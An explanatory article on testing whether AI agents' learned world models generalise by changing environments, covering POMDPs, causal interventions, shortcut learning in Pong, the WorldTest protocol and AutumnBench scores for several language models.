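# Testing whether a learned world model generalises by changing the environment

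## Environments, world models and why testing in the training environment is not enough

A world model is whatever inside an agent lets it predict how its environment will respond to its actions. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a person, and its environment is whatever it acts on. World models matter in artificial intelligence because an agent that can predict the consequences of its actions does not need to try every one, and because the same knowledge should carry over to tasks the agent never trained on. Testing for a world model is difficult because agents often do well in the environment where they learned by relying on patterns that happen to hold there, and a test in the same environment leaves those patterns intact. Some researchers therefore change part of the environment after the agent has learned, and score the agent in the changed version.

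### The parts of an environment

The standard description of an environment is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) used techniques from operations research to work out how an agent should act in a POMDP. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain what a world model is for using the example of a kitchen, which also illustrates the parts of a POMDP well.

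Suppose someone is cooking a stew in a covered pot. The state is everything about the kitchen at one moment that affects what happens next, such as the temperature of the stew, the setting of the burner and which drawer holds the knives. The actions are what the cook can do, such as turning the knob, lifting the lid or opening a drawer. The observations are what the cook sees, hears and smells. They leave out part of the state, because the lid hides the stew and the closed drawers hide the knives, so the process is called "partially observable". "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects the future.

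Two rules connect these parts. The transition function gives the next state, or the probabilities of several possible ones, from the present state and the action. For example, if the cook turns the knob up, the stew will be hotter in a minute. The observation function gives what the cook perceives. When the stew is boiling under a lid, the cook can see steam and hear a rattle but can't see the meat.

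Warrier and colleagues write an environment as a tuple ⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩, for states, actions, observations, transition function and observation function. Many versions add a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. They leave it out of the environment that the agent explores because they want to know whether the agent has learned how that environment works, not whether it is good at one task there. A tester can change each component separately. Moving the knives to another drawer changes the state, and a burner that heats twice as fast changes the transition function. A steamed-up window in the lid changes the observation function, and locking the knob removes an action.

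### Policies and world models

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed. A single observation is often ambiguous, so a good policy may also use earlier ones. For example, a cook who cannot see the stew judges it by the steam and the clock. A recipe card that lists every step is a rigid policy. A cook who can also work out what would happen if the oven ran twenty degrees too hot has a world model.

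*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. For testing, the useful distinction is between explicit and implicit models.

An explicit world model is a network that predicts the next state. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a predictor takes the latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. The model is "not itself a policy", so a separate planner chooses the actions. The planner runs many candidate action sequences through the predictor, picks the one with the best predicted outcome, carries out its first few actions and plans again. Because the world model is a separate component,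 a tester can run it and measure its predictions.

An implicit world model is knowledge that shows only in behaviour. An agent that has learned by trial and error to choose good actions may contain no next-state predictor at all, and whatever it has learned about the environment lies somewhere in the weights that produce its actions. (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses "implicit" a little differently, for models that store world knowledge in learned representations and reason over those without simulating anything.)

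Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have a world model. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment and receives goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence. It reaches each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. By giving the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways and noting which it pursues, an observer can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For an optimal agent (δ = 0), with n = 51 and P = 0.5, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. The theorem gives no guarantee for agents that optimise only the immediate outcome of their next action, or for agents trained only to win one game. Most of the agents that researchers have tested by altering a game were trained only to win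 that game, so the theorem does not settle whether they have world models.

### Causal structure, surface regularities and interventions

The causal structure of an environment is which parts determine which others, and so what would happen if someone set one of them from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, which three equations describe:

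- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how cooked the meat is = flame × meat on the grill

With the gas connected, the igniter pressed, the meat on and the knob at 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

An intervention sets a variable or replaces a rule from outside and leaves the rest as it was. For example, someone could set the grill alight with kerosene and a match, so that the flame no longer depends on the gas. This means replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = 1". The meat now comes out rare, although the knob is still at 3. The intervention on the flame affects the meat but never the knob, and someone who knows the equations can predict this before lighting the match.

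A surface regularity is a pattern that holds in the base environment, where the agent learned, but does not produce the outcome. The encyclopedia's entry on *Causation and Manipulability* gives the classic example of a barometer, whose reading correlates with storms because atmospheric pressure drives both. Moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. The manipulation has to be "surgical", though, because the correlation will stay just as strong if an experimenter checks the pressure first and sets the needle to match.

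A barometer works for forecasting and fails only when something breaks the link between its needle and the air pressure. This doesn't happen in data from ordinary use, so that data can't reveal the failure. For this reason, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says a useful model should predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together.

### Why good scores can come from the wrong rule

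Researchers have mostly judged agents by the reward they collect, and explicit world models by prediction error, the distance between the predicted next frame or latent state and the real one. They usually measure both under conditions close to those of training. Maes and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned reusable knowledge of the dynamics or is only exploiting correlations.

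An agent's own routine can create a regularity that the agent comes to depend on, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. Their everyday example is a person who flips the light switch on leaving a room, even when the lights are already off. In their maze experiment, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must enter the goal of the same colour at the far end, for a reward of +1 against a penalty of −1. Once the agent has settled on one route for green and another for purple, it can tell the colour from its position and forget the signal without losing reward. This habit is optimal as long as the agent keeps to those routes, so reward in the training maze gives it no incentive to remember the signal. Suau and colleagues then added a patch of ice that made trained agents slip from one route to the other. The agents could no longer choose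 the right goal, even though the goals and the meaning of the signal had stayed the same.

A different weakness of prediction error is that it can be low even when the model has not learned the effects of the agent's actions, because most of what happens next in an environment does not depend on them. If a trolley rolls forward ten centimetres per step and a push adds or subtracts one, a predictor that outputs "ten" for either push has an average squared error of 1, while one that expects the trolley to stand still has an error of 101. The first predictor has far less error but is still no help in choosing a push, because it predicts the same result for both.

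Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, turned this into a measurement. They restored a simulator to the same state many times, ran different action sequences from it, and split the squared error exactly in two:

average of ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

Here pⱼ is the predicted outcome of sequence j, zⱼ the real one, and the bars mark averages over all the sequences. The term ‖p̄ − z̄‖² is the error common to every action, and the other term is the error in the differences that actions make. (For the trolley predictor that always outputs "ten", these come to 0 and 1.)

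The part of the prediction error common to all actions was larger than the part that differed between actions in 14 of 16 combinations of four model families and four control tasks. In six of those 14, however, artificially correcting only the differences between actions improved the ranking of candidate plans more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. In a separate study of another model, correcting the common part helped more on two tasks. Recorded data add to the problem because the next action can often be inferred from recent motion, so a predictor can fit the data while making little use of its action input.

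Min and colleagues also report an extreme case, in which removing the term that keeps one model's latent states spread out made the representation collapse. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, because latent states that hardly vary are easy to predict, but success also fell on every task.

Models that predict equally well can also differ in how useful they are for planning. In a simulated coffee shop, *CASSANDRA* (2026) found no statistical difference in prediction accuracy between its full method and stripped-down versions. It warns that an accurate model can still lead to bad plans if it doesn't capture causal relations.

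In the best-known example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict trajectories accurately even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further, on a small dataset, to output the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it produced implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed from one slice of the data to another. The test is indirect, since a network might hold the right law in a form that a little further training does not bring out. Even so, what the network had used to predict orbits gave it little help in predicting forces.

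### Watching the paddle in Pong

The Atari game Pong combines these problems. Two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and the console moves the opponent's paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. The opponent's paddle therefore follows the ball with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a correlation above 99% between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore return the ball by watching either one. The opponent's paddle corresponds to the barometer, and the ball to the atmospheric pressure.

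Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut while examining agents they had built to be legible, which base their decisions on readable quantities such as the distance between two objects. One such agent positioned its paddle according to the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. They suggest that the opponent's paddle is the steadier cue because the ball flickers on the Atari screen. Flicker cannot be the whole explanation, because *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found the same flaw in a separate version of Pong that gives the agent the ball's exact position and velocity. Agents in that version reached a perfect average score of 21.

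Reward does not reveal any of this, and neither did the usual method of inspecting a network. For ordinary deep networks, Delfosse and colleagues drew importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope from an agent that understood the game.

Explicit models can fail in the same way. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) fitted equations to the console's memory during play to recover the rules of the game. Their method produced an equation that sets the speed of the opponent's paddle equal to the ball's vertical speed. This equation is simpler than the real rule and agrees with it in the vast majority of recorded moments. The two can be distinguished by placing the ball below the paddle but moving upwards, where the real rule sends the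 paddle down and the fitted one sends it up. Dillies and colleagues propose a similar intervention, in which they change the ball's speed and check whether the paddle's movement changes directly with it.

The same remedy works for agents without an explicit model. Change one component of the environment, hold the rest fixed, and see whether behaviour changes as the true rules say it should. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, do this to Pong by overwriting the console's memory so that the opponent's paddle freezes whenever the ball is heading for the agent. The ball flies as before and the agent's controls work as before, so an agent that follows the ball should play on as if nothing had happened, while one that follows the paddle has lost its guide. (When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible,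 their trained agents dropped to the level of random play.)

Other changes call for different behaviour. A cook whose new burner heats twice as fast should turn it down sooner. The tester therefore has to work out from the true rules, before the test, what a competent agent would do. It also helps if the altered version is no harder than the original, because a drop in score then suggests that the agent relied on a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues therefore favour changes that people handle easily.

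## How a challenge environment is derived from a base environment

Blüml and colleagues edited one game by hand to test Pong agents. Warrier and colleagues developed the same idea into a general protocol, WorldTest, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The agent first explores a base environment without rewards or goals. The tester then scores it in a challenge environment, which is an altered version of the base environment with an added objective. The score depends only on the agent's behaviour, so people and programs can take the same test.

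### Environment-level queries

Each test starts from an environment-level query, a question whose answer depends on the whole environment and not on one recorded trajectory (a single sequence of observations and actions). An example is "Can anyone make a stew in this kitchen without the oven?" A video of someone doing it would prove that the answer is yes, but no number of videos of failed attempts could prove that it is no. "What did the cook see after turning the knob?" is not an environment-level query, because a video of that one trajectory would answer it. Formally, a query is a computable function q: 𝔐 → Y, where 𝔐 is the set of all possible environments and Y is the set of possible answers.

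In WorldTest, the tester turns the query into an environment where acting well amounts to answering correctly. If the tester put the query in words, only agents that use language could answer, and someone would have to mark the answers. Some benchmarks require agents to answer with a program or a causal graph, which makes it hard to compare people with machines.

### The derivation function

The function τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H) derives the challenge environment M′ from the base environment M. For example, a tester might want to know whether a cook understands how long a stew keeps cooking after the gas fails.

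- M = ⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩ is the base environment. Here it is the ordinary kitchen.
- ξ is a parameter that picks out one instance of the query. The tester draws it at random from a distribution P_Ξ. Here it is the minute at which the gas fails.
- M′ = ⟨S′, A′, O′, T′, Ω′⟩ is the challenge environment. Here it is a kitchen where the burner goes out at minute ξ and the cook can only wait or serve.
- R is the objective function, which turns the observations and actions of a whole run into a number. Here it is 1 if the cook serves tender meat and 0 otherwise.
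- H is the horizon, the number of steps in the run. Here it is 90 steps of one minute each.

The function τ is deterministic, so the same M and ξ always produce the same test. One τ defines a type of task, and each value of ξ gives one instance of it. AutumnBench, the benchmark that Warrier and colleagues built on the protocol, uses three such functions. The challenge environment can keep the base environment's transition rules. In AutumnBench's planning tasks, the only changes are that the agent has a new goal and can no longer start again.

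The definition doesn't guarantee that a high score means a correct answer. A cook who always serves after an hour will succeed for some values of ξ without knowing anything about residual heat. Drawing many values makes such a fixed strategy less likely to work, but the tester is still responsible for choosing an M′ and an R that a wrong model can't satisfy.

### The six steps of a test

1. The tester discloses the type of task. The agent learns what it will be able to do and observe (A′ and O′) and what form the score takes, such as success or failure.
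2. The agent explores M for as long as it likes. It can reset the environment to its starting state, and it decides when to move on.
3. The tester draws ξ and computes M′, R and H.
4. The agent uses its internal model to produce a policy π: (O′)* → Δ(A′), which assigns probabilities to the next action given all the observations so far.
5. The agent follows this policy in M′ for H steps.
6. The tester computes the score from the history of the run.

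Until the test begins, the tester withholds the value of ξ, the changed rules T′ and Ω′, the exact targets, and every observation from M′. Before the cook explores, the tester would tell them that the gas will fail and that good timing earns the point, but not when the gas will fail.

Disclosing the task type prevents an agent that understands the environment from failing because it misunderstood the task. It also influences what the agent explores. A cook who has heard about the gas will probably practise turning the burner off, and may never open the drawers. The agent therefore explores without rewards but knows roughly what the test will be, and the score measures the model it built with that knowledge.

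### Contextual MDPs: drawing variants from a family

A more common approach starts from a family of environments. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a family as a contextual Markov decision process (contextual MDP). Its members differ in a context c, which may be a random seed or a list of physical settings. The full state is a pair (s′, c), and c must stay fixed for a whole episode (one run from start to finish). The context can affect the starting state, the transition function, the observation function and the reward, but all members share the same actions.

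The tester chooses one set of contexts for training and another for testing, and measures the agent's average return (its total reward per episode) on the test set. In Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, an agent usually trains on 200 levels of one game for 25 million steps, then plays levels from the full range. Researchers often also report the generalisation gap, the average return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. The gap is misleading by itself, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero.

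A new seed changes many things about a level at once, so if the score drops, the tester cannot tell which change caused it. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend simulators with factors of variation, properties such as friction that the tester can set independently. In their example, the agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that the agent has seen separately but never together. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside the training ranges, so there is less reason to expect success. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) applies the same description to learned world models, treating physical properties such as gravity and friction as a context that the agent cannot observe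 directly.

In these terms, a WorldTest agent trains on a single context. Kirk and colleagues consider this a very demanding setting, and found that benchmarks with one training context mostly changed only how things looked. Across the 55 environments in their survey, 42 could vary the state, but only 19 could vary the rules, or dynamics, which are harder to build into a simulator as adjustable settings.

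WorldTest also allows changes that a contextual MDP rules out or handles awkwardly. The function τ can alter the set of actions or change a rule partway through a run. A contextual MDP could represent such a rule change only by including the time of the change in the context and adding a clock to the state. An average over contexts measures how well an agent copes with a range of variants, while a WorldTest score is meant to measure whether the agent can answer a particular query.

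### Whether the base environment settles the right answer

A low score counts against an agent's world model only if a good model of the base environment would have led to a higher score. Freezing the opponent's paddle in Pong meets this condition, because the ball still moves by the old rules. Secretly making a kitchen burner heat twice as fast does not, because a cook with a perfect model of the old kitchen will burn the stew, while a cook who knows nothing and habitually undercooks may do better.

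Irpan and Song (2019) propose in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Changing the background textures in a game satisfies this principle. A hidden change of gravity in a robot simulation usually violates it, because the robot's policy often receives only its joint positions and velocities at one instant. Gravity affects how velocities change over time, so such a policy cannot distinguish strong gravity from weak, even though they require different actions.

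Irpan and Song describe two repairs. The tester can give the policy the value of gravity as an extra input, or give it the history of the run so that it can estimate gravity. They cite an earlier experiment in which a policy with memory learned to do this without explicit instruction. The second repair is incomplete because the history contains no information about gravity until the robot has moved.

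The base environment may also determine the right answer even when the agent's experience of it does not. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows where they are, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so the map is the better choice. In a new zoo, it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows is better.

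They model this situation as an "epistemic POMDP". At the start of each episode, an environment is drawn at random from all those that fit the agent's training experience, weighted by how probable each one is. The agent is not told which one it is in. The best policy for the test has the highest expected return over that draw. This makes both high and low scores harder to interpret, because a robot that always looks through the windows will do well in new zoos even if it knows very little about maps.

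### Zero-shot and adaptation tests

In a zero-shot test, the tester scores the agent in the changed environment without letting it learn there first. In an adaptation test, the agent gets some experience of the change before or during scoring. The distinction isn't always sharp. Kirk and colleagues allow a zero-shot agent to remember what has happened in the current episode and adjust to it, as long as it doesn't train on the test environment or carry anything over from an earlier episode there. The policies in WorldTest can also respond to everything they have observed during the run.

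In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured an agent's performance on a single change, both before and after further learning. The agent learned to fetch a key and open a door in a small grid world. After 500,000 steps, that key stopped working and a different one opened the door. Without further learning, the agent scored 0.05, compared with zero for an agent acting at random. It scored 0.22 after one episode of learning and levelled off at around 0.8 after about 300,000 more steps.

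The 0.05 is weak evidence about the agent's world model, because nothing in the original environment suggested that the keys would swap roles. An agent that understood the old rules perfectly would also have gone for the old key. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis that uses the same grid worlds, the agent also cannot observe a change directly and becomes aware of it only by experiencing it. Only an adaptation test is fair for changes of this kind, and it mainly measures how fast the agent learns.

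An agent's score can also stay high when it has missed the change completely. Balloch and colleagues include "shortcut" changes, such as a locked door that is now always unlocked. An agent that still fetches the key will reach the goal as before, and the only sign that it hasn't noticed the change is the unnecessary steps it takes.

Running both tests on the same agent helps to separate what it already knew from what it learned during the test. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) did this with 25 games that its agent had never seen. An agent that explored without a learned world model scored 0.149. Adding a world model trained beforehand and then frozen raised the score by about 0.03, to 0.181, and letting the model keep learning during the game raised it by about another 0.27, to 0.455. The benefit of this further learning varied between games, and in 13 of the 20 games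 examined individually, the frozen and the learning agent cleared the first level equally often.

### An illustration: the switch, the lamp and the door

In a hypothetical example, a room contains a switch and a lamp, and there is a door out of sight around the corner. Every episode begins with the switch off, the lamp dark and the door closed. Flipping the switch on lights the lamp and opens the door, and flipping it off turns off the lamp and closes the door. Nothing else affects either of them. While exploring, the agent can flip the switch and walk around the corner to look at the door.

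Two models fit every trajectory in the base environment. Model L is "lamp lit means door open", and model S is "switch on means door open". They agree because the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on, but only S matches the wiring.

More varied exploration would not help, because the room's wiring keeps the lamp and the switch in step whatever the agent does, so the tester has to change the room. Varied exploration does help when a misleading pattern comes from behaviour. In an example from *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026), a self-driving car's model may learn to accelerate when the car in the next lane moves, although the real reason to accelerate is the green light. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell made agents act at random part of the time while collecting data, and the more random the behaviour, the better the resulting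 models predicted unfamiliar behaviour.

In the test, the agent makes one choice. It scores 1 if it heads for the door when the door is open, or takes a longer way out when the door is closed.

| Change | What the agent faces | Model L predicts | Model S predicts | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the wire from switch to lamp (transition function) | Switch on, lamp dark | Closed | Open | Yes |
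| Start with the lamp lit and the switch off (state) | Switch off, lamp lit | Open | Closed | Yes |
| Hide the lamp (observation function) | Switch on, lamp not visible | Nothing, unless the agent infers that the lamp is lit | Open | Only without that inference |
| Remove the flip action (actions) | Switch off, lamp dark | Closed | Closed | No |

Each change separates the models only under certain conditions. Cutting the wire works only if the switch is on, because with the switch off the lamp is dark and both models predict a closed door. Starting with the lamp lit works only until the first flip, after which the lamp matches the switch again. Hiding the lamp detects an agent that reacts directly to the light, but not one that believes L and also knows that the switch controls the lamp. That agent can deduce that the lamp is lit and will choose correctly for the wrong reason.

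A modification can help show which model an agent has only if rival models predict different results under it. Scientists choose experiments on the same principle. *Model Selection in Systems Biology Depends on Experimental Design* describes a search for the experiment that maximises the Hellinger distance between the results that competing models predict. This distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no possible result in common. With the switch and lamp set as in the table, cutting the wire gives a distance of 1, as does starting with the lamp lit. Removing the flip action gives a distance of 0, even though it may make the task harder. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* recommends simulating each theory under the chosen design before running the experiment. For a challenge environment, this would mean writing one program that follows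 L and another that follows S, and checking that their scores differ.

Real agents make the same mistake as model L. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes two driving programs that learned by imitating a human driver. One could see a dashboard light that came on whenever the driver braked, and the other had the dashboard masked out. Both fitted the training data well, but the program that could see the light learned to brake only when the light was already on, and did badly on the road. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed that extra information can worsen performance in this way, and used targeted interventions to find the right causal model. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) intervened on the starting state, much as the tester does by lighting the lamp, to identify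 which observations an imitator should ignore.

The agent's experience supported L and S equally, so choosing according to L is not a reasoning error. If the agent prefers S, the preference must come from something else, such as general knowledge about switches. Passing the test does not establish that the agent uses S, because a third model, "an odd number of flips means door open", also fits every base trajectory and agrees with S in every row of the table. To separate those two, the tester could start the agent with the switch already on, the lamp lit and the door open. The third model would then predict a closed door, because there have been no flips.

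## AutumnBench: three derived tests in 43 grid worlds

In AutumnBench, Warrier and colleagues apply WorldTest to 43 small worlds made of coloured cells, which pose the same kind of problem as the room with the lamp. Each world has three tests, for a total of 129 problems.

### The worlds and their rules

Each world is a square grid containing up to about five kinds of object. Grids range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 cells, and most are 16 × 16. At each time step, the agent can press one of four arrow keys, click on a cell, or do nothing (a "no-op"). While exploring, it can also reset the world.

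Six of the worlds resemble Atari games, and fifteen imitate something physical, such as buoyancy, plant growth or building a sandcastle. In 25 worlds, objects visibly move or change even when the agent does nothing. In two others, only a hidden part of the state, such as a timer, changes without the agent acting. Seventeen worlds are stochastic, so the same action in the same state can have different results.

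Warrier and colleagues wanted worlds that were new to everyone but easy for people to understand. But fourteen of the worlds mirror a known board game or puzzle, such as Nim, where players take turns removing objects from piles. An agent that recognises the game may have less to learn by exploring.

All 43 worlds are programs in Autumn, a language that Ria Das and colleagues introduced in 2023 for describing causes and effects on a grid. A program starts with the size of the grid, the kinds of object, their starting positions, and what each object does by default when the agent does nothing. The other rules are "on" clauses, each of which pairs a condition p with a state change i. If p(s, a) holds for the current state s and action a, the next state is i(s).

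One example program describes a treasure hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent moves a grey cell, the probe, and a blue bar along the top row gives a noisy reading of the distance to the nearest treasure. The clause `(on up (= agent (moveUp agent)))` makes the up arrow move the probe up one cell. Another clause reveals a hidden treasure when the agent clicks on it. In POMDP terms, the state is the program's variables, including the positions of the hidden treasures. The observation is only the colours on the grid, and where two objects overlap, the agent sees the upper one.

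Each rule is a separate clause, so a tester can rewrite one without changing the others, as with the gas grill equations.

Before the reward-free exploration, people get a tutorial on the kind of test that will follow, and language models get a written description of it. The models receive the grid as rows of colour names, can keep notes in a scratchpad, and are told to work out the rules of the world.

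### Masked frames: hiding part of the view

In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recording from the world it has just explored. It can step forwards and backwards through the frames and see which action came before each one, but it cannot act in the world. Towards the end, a mask covers part of the grid. The agent chooses which of six patterns lies behind the mask in the final frame, and scores 1 for the right choice and 0 for any other.

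This test changes the observation function but not the transition function. An agent that knows the rules can work out what is behind the mask by starting from its last full view of the grid and applying the rules to each recorded action in turn. In a stochastic world, what happens behind the mask can vary, so Warrier and colleagues designed each task to have exactly one correct option however the random events turn out.

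Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but an agent can do well with an incomplete model. A blind guess is right one time in six, and an agent can improve on that by ruling out patterns that look wrong, without working out what happened behind the mask.

### Change detection: replacing a rule partway through

In change detection, the transition function changes during the run. The agent starts in what looks like the base world and can act freely, but at some point a new rule replaces one of the old ones. When the agent thinks this has happened, it stops, looks back through the frames of its run, and submits the first one that shows the change.

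To build the task, the tester writes a second Autumn program, M′, in which one clause has a guard g(s, a), a condition on the state and the action. The new rule takes effect when the guard first becomes true, so the agent's behaviour influences when the change happens. An agent that never meets the condition will never see the change.

Warrier and colleagues define the change time t* as follows:

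t* = min { t ≥ 1 : P_M(o₀:ₜ = o′₀:ₜ | a₁:ₜ) = 0 and P_M(o₀:ₜ₋₁ = o′₀:ₜ₋₁ | a₁:ₜ₋₁) > 0 }

Here o′₀:ₜ is everything the agent has observed up to step t, and a₁:ₜ is its actions so far. P_M is the probability that the base world M would produce those observations in response to those actions. The change time t* is thus the first step at which the agent observes something impossible under the old rules. The definition also requires the guard to become true exactly at t*, so the agent observes the effect of a rule change as soon as it happens.

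Suppose a tester alters the treasure hunt so that pressing "up" in the bottom row moves the probe two cells instead of one. Then t* is the step at which the agent first presses "up" in that row. The noisy blue bar may have given odd readings earlier, but those were also possible in the original world. An agent that mistakes the first odd reading for the change will report it too early. To avoid this, the agent has to know which outcomes the original world allows, including rare ones, and a recording of ordinary play doesn't contain them all.

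The definition also limits which changes a tester can use. Making the bar read too long more often would change the rule, but every sequence of readings would still be possible, so t* would never occur.

### The score for a late report

If the agent submits frame t, its score is:

- 0 if t is earlier than t* − 1
- 1 if t is t* − 1 or t*
- 1.377 · f(t) − 1.178 if t is later than t*, where f(t) = 1 / (1 − (t/t*) · e^(−t/t*))

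The formula for late reports depends only on the ratio t/t*. The term (t/t*) · e^(−t/t*) is largest when t = t* and shrinks towards zero as t grows, so f falls from about 1.58 towards 1. The score falls with it:

| Frame submitted | Score |
|---|---|
| t* | 1.00 |
| 1.5 t* | 0.89 |
| 2 t* | 0.71 |
| 3 t* | 0.44 |
| 5 t* | 0.25 |
| 10 t* | 0.20 |

Because the formula uses a ratio, the penalty for a late report depends on when the rule changed. A report ten steps late scores 0.44 if the rule changed at step 5, and 0.99 if it changed at step 100.

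The score also never reaches zero. As t grows, it approaches 1.377 − 1.178, or about 0.20. An agent can earn this much by carrying on until the change has almost certainly happened and then submitting the latest frame, whether or not it has noticed anything. A report two steps early, by contrast, earns nothing, even from an agent that understands the world well and has miscounted. (Setting both constants to e − 1, or about 1.718, would have made the score fall from 1 to 0.)

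### Planning: adding a goal and removing the reset

In the planning test, the agent acts in the base world under the same rules as before, but now has a goal. It sees the colours that one part of the grid must show, and scores 1 if it produces them and 0 otherwise. The rest of the grid can end in any state.

The tester also removes the reset action. While exploring, the agent could recover from any mistake by resetting, so it could safely learn by trial and error which actions are irreversible. In the test, an irreversible action may make the goal permanently unreachable.

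The agent has to work out whether and how it can get from the starting state to the target. In a deterministic world, it could sometimes succeed by repeating a sequence of actions remembered from exploration, although it cannot practise for a target it hasn't yet seen. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because an agent that knows the rules may still search badly for a plan.

### The human baseline

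Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online, after screening out those who were colour-blind or failed attention and comprehension checks. Each person attempted five problems of one type, giving 20 attempts per problem.

The human score for a problem is the 80th percentile of those 20 attempts. Warrier and colleagues chose this figure to represent an engaged participant, because online participants vary widely in effort. On a problem that scores either 0 or 1, the 80th percentile is 1 if at least about five of the 20 attempts succeed. The human baseline of 90.2% therefore shows that on nearly every problem, a fair share of people can succeed, though the average participant probably scored lower.

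Each model attempted each problem once, so the comparison is between a single model run and one of the better human attempts. This explains part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain most of it, given how low the models scored.

### What the models scored

Five of the models date from 2025: o3 from OpenAI, Claude 4 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Qwen3-235B from Alibaba. Their overall scores ranged from 15.7% for Qwen to 27.5% for o3. In 2026, Warrier and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether newer models had caught up with people, and it scored 39.9%.

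| Model (year of release) | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 (2025) | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

On the 43 masked-frame tasks, the 2025 models did little better than chance. Blind guessing would get about 7 right on average, and 11 or more roughly one time in ten. Both Gemini models got 11 right, and o3 got 12. Opus 4.6 got 19, far more than guessing would plausibly produce.

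Opus 4.6 also gained the most in planning, solving 24 of 43 tasks. It was the only model to beat an agent that presses random keys for up to 1,000 steps and reaches the goal about 40% of the time.

Change detection shows no such progress. Opus 4.6 scored slightly below o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the best average, 22.2%, is about what an agent would get by always reporting the change very late. The agent would first have to trigger the change, but this usually takes no skill, because random play does it within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases. An agent that played randomly for 1,000 steps and then submitted the last frame would therefore average at least 16%, and three of the six models scored less than that. An average near 20% is thus no evidence that a model can recognise a change of rule, although a model could also reach it by identifying a fifth of the changes exactly and failing on the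 rest.

Warrier and colleagues describe a challenge environment as one that only an agent with a correct world model can solve. AutumnBench doesn't fully meet this standard, because guessing, random play and late reports all earn points.

In 12 of the 43 worlds, all six models scored zero on all three tests. The zeros for masked frames are not very informative, because six models guessing at random would all miss the same frame about a third of the time. The zeros in change detection are more informative, because a late report always scores above zero. A model that scored zero must have reported too early or never submitted a frame from after the change.

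The 2025 models did significantly better in stochastic worlds than in deterministic ones, while people did about equally well in both, so randomness was not the models' main difficulty. When Warrier and colleagues ranked the five 2025 models by cost per problem, scores rose with cost in only 25 of the 43 worlds. This is weak evidence about what extra computation would do for any one model, because the models differ in much besides cost.

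### Seeing evidence against a rule and keeping the rule

Warrier and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how poorly the models revised their beliefs. The models often identified something in the test that contradicted a rule they had inferred while exploring, but still tended to answer using the old rule.

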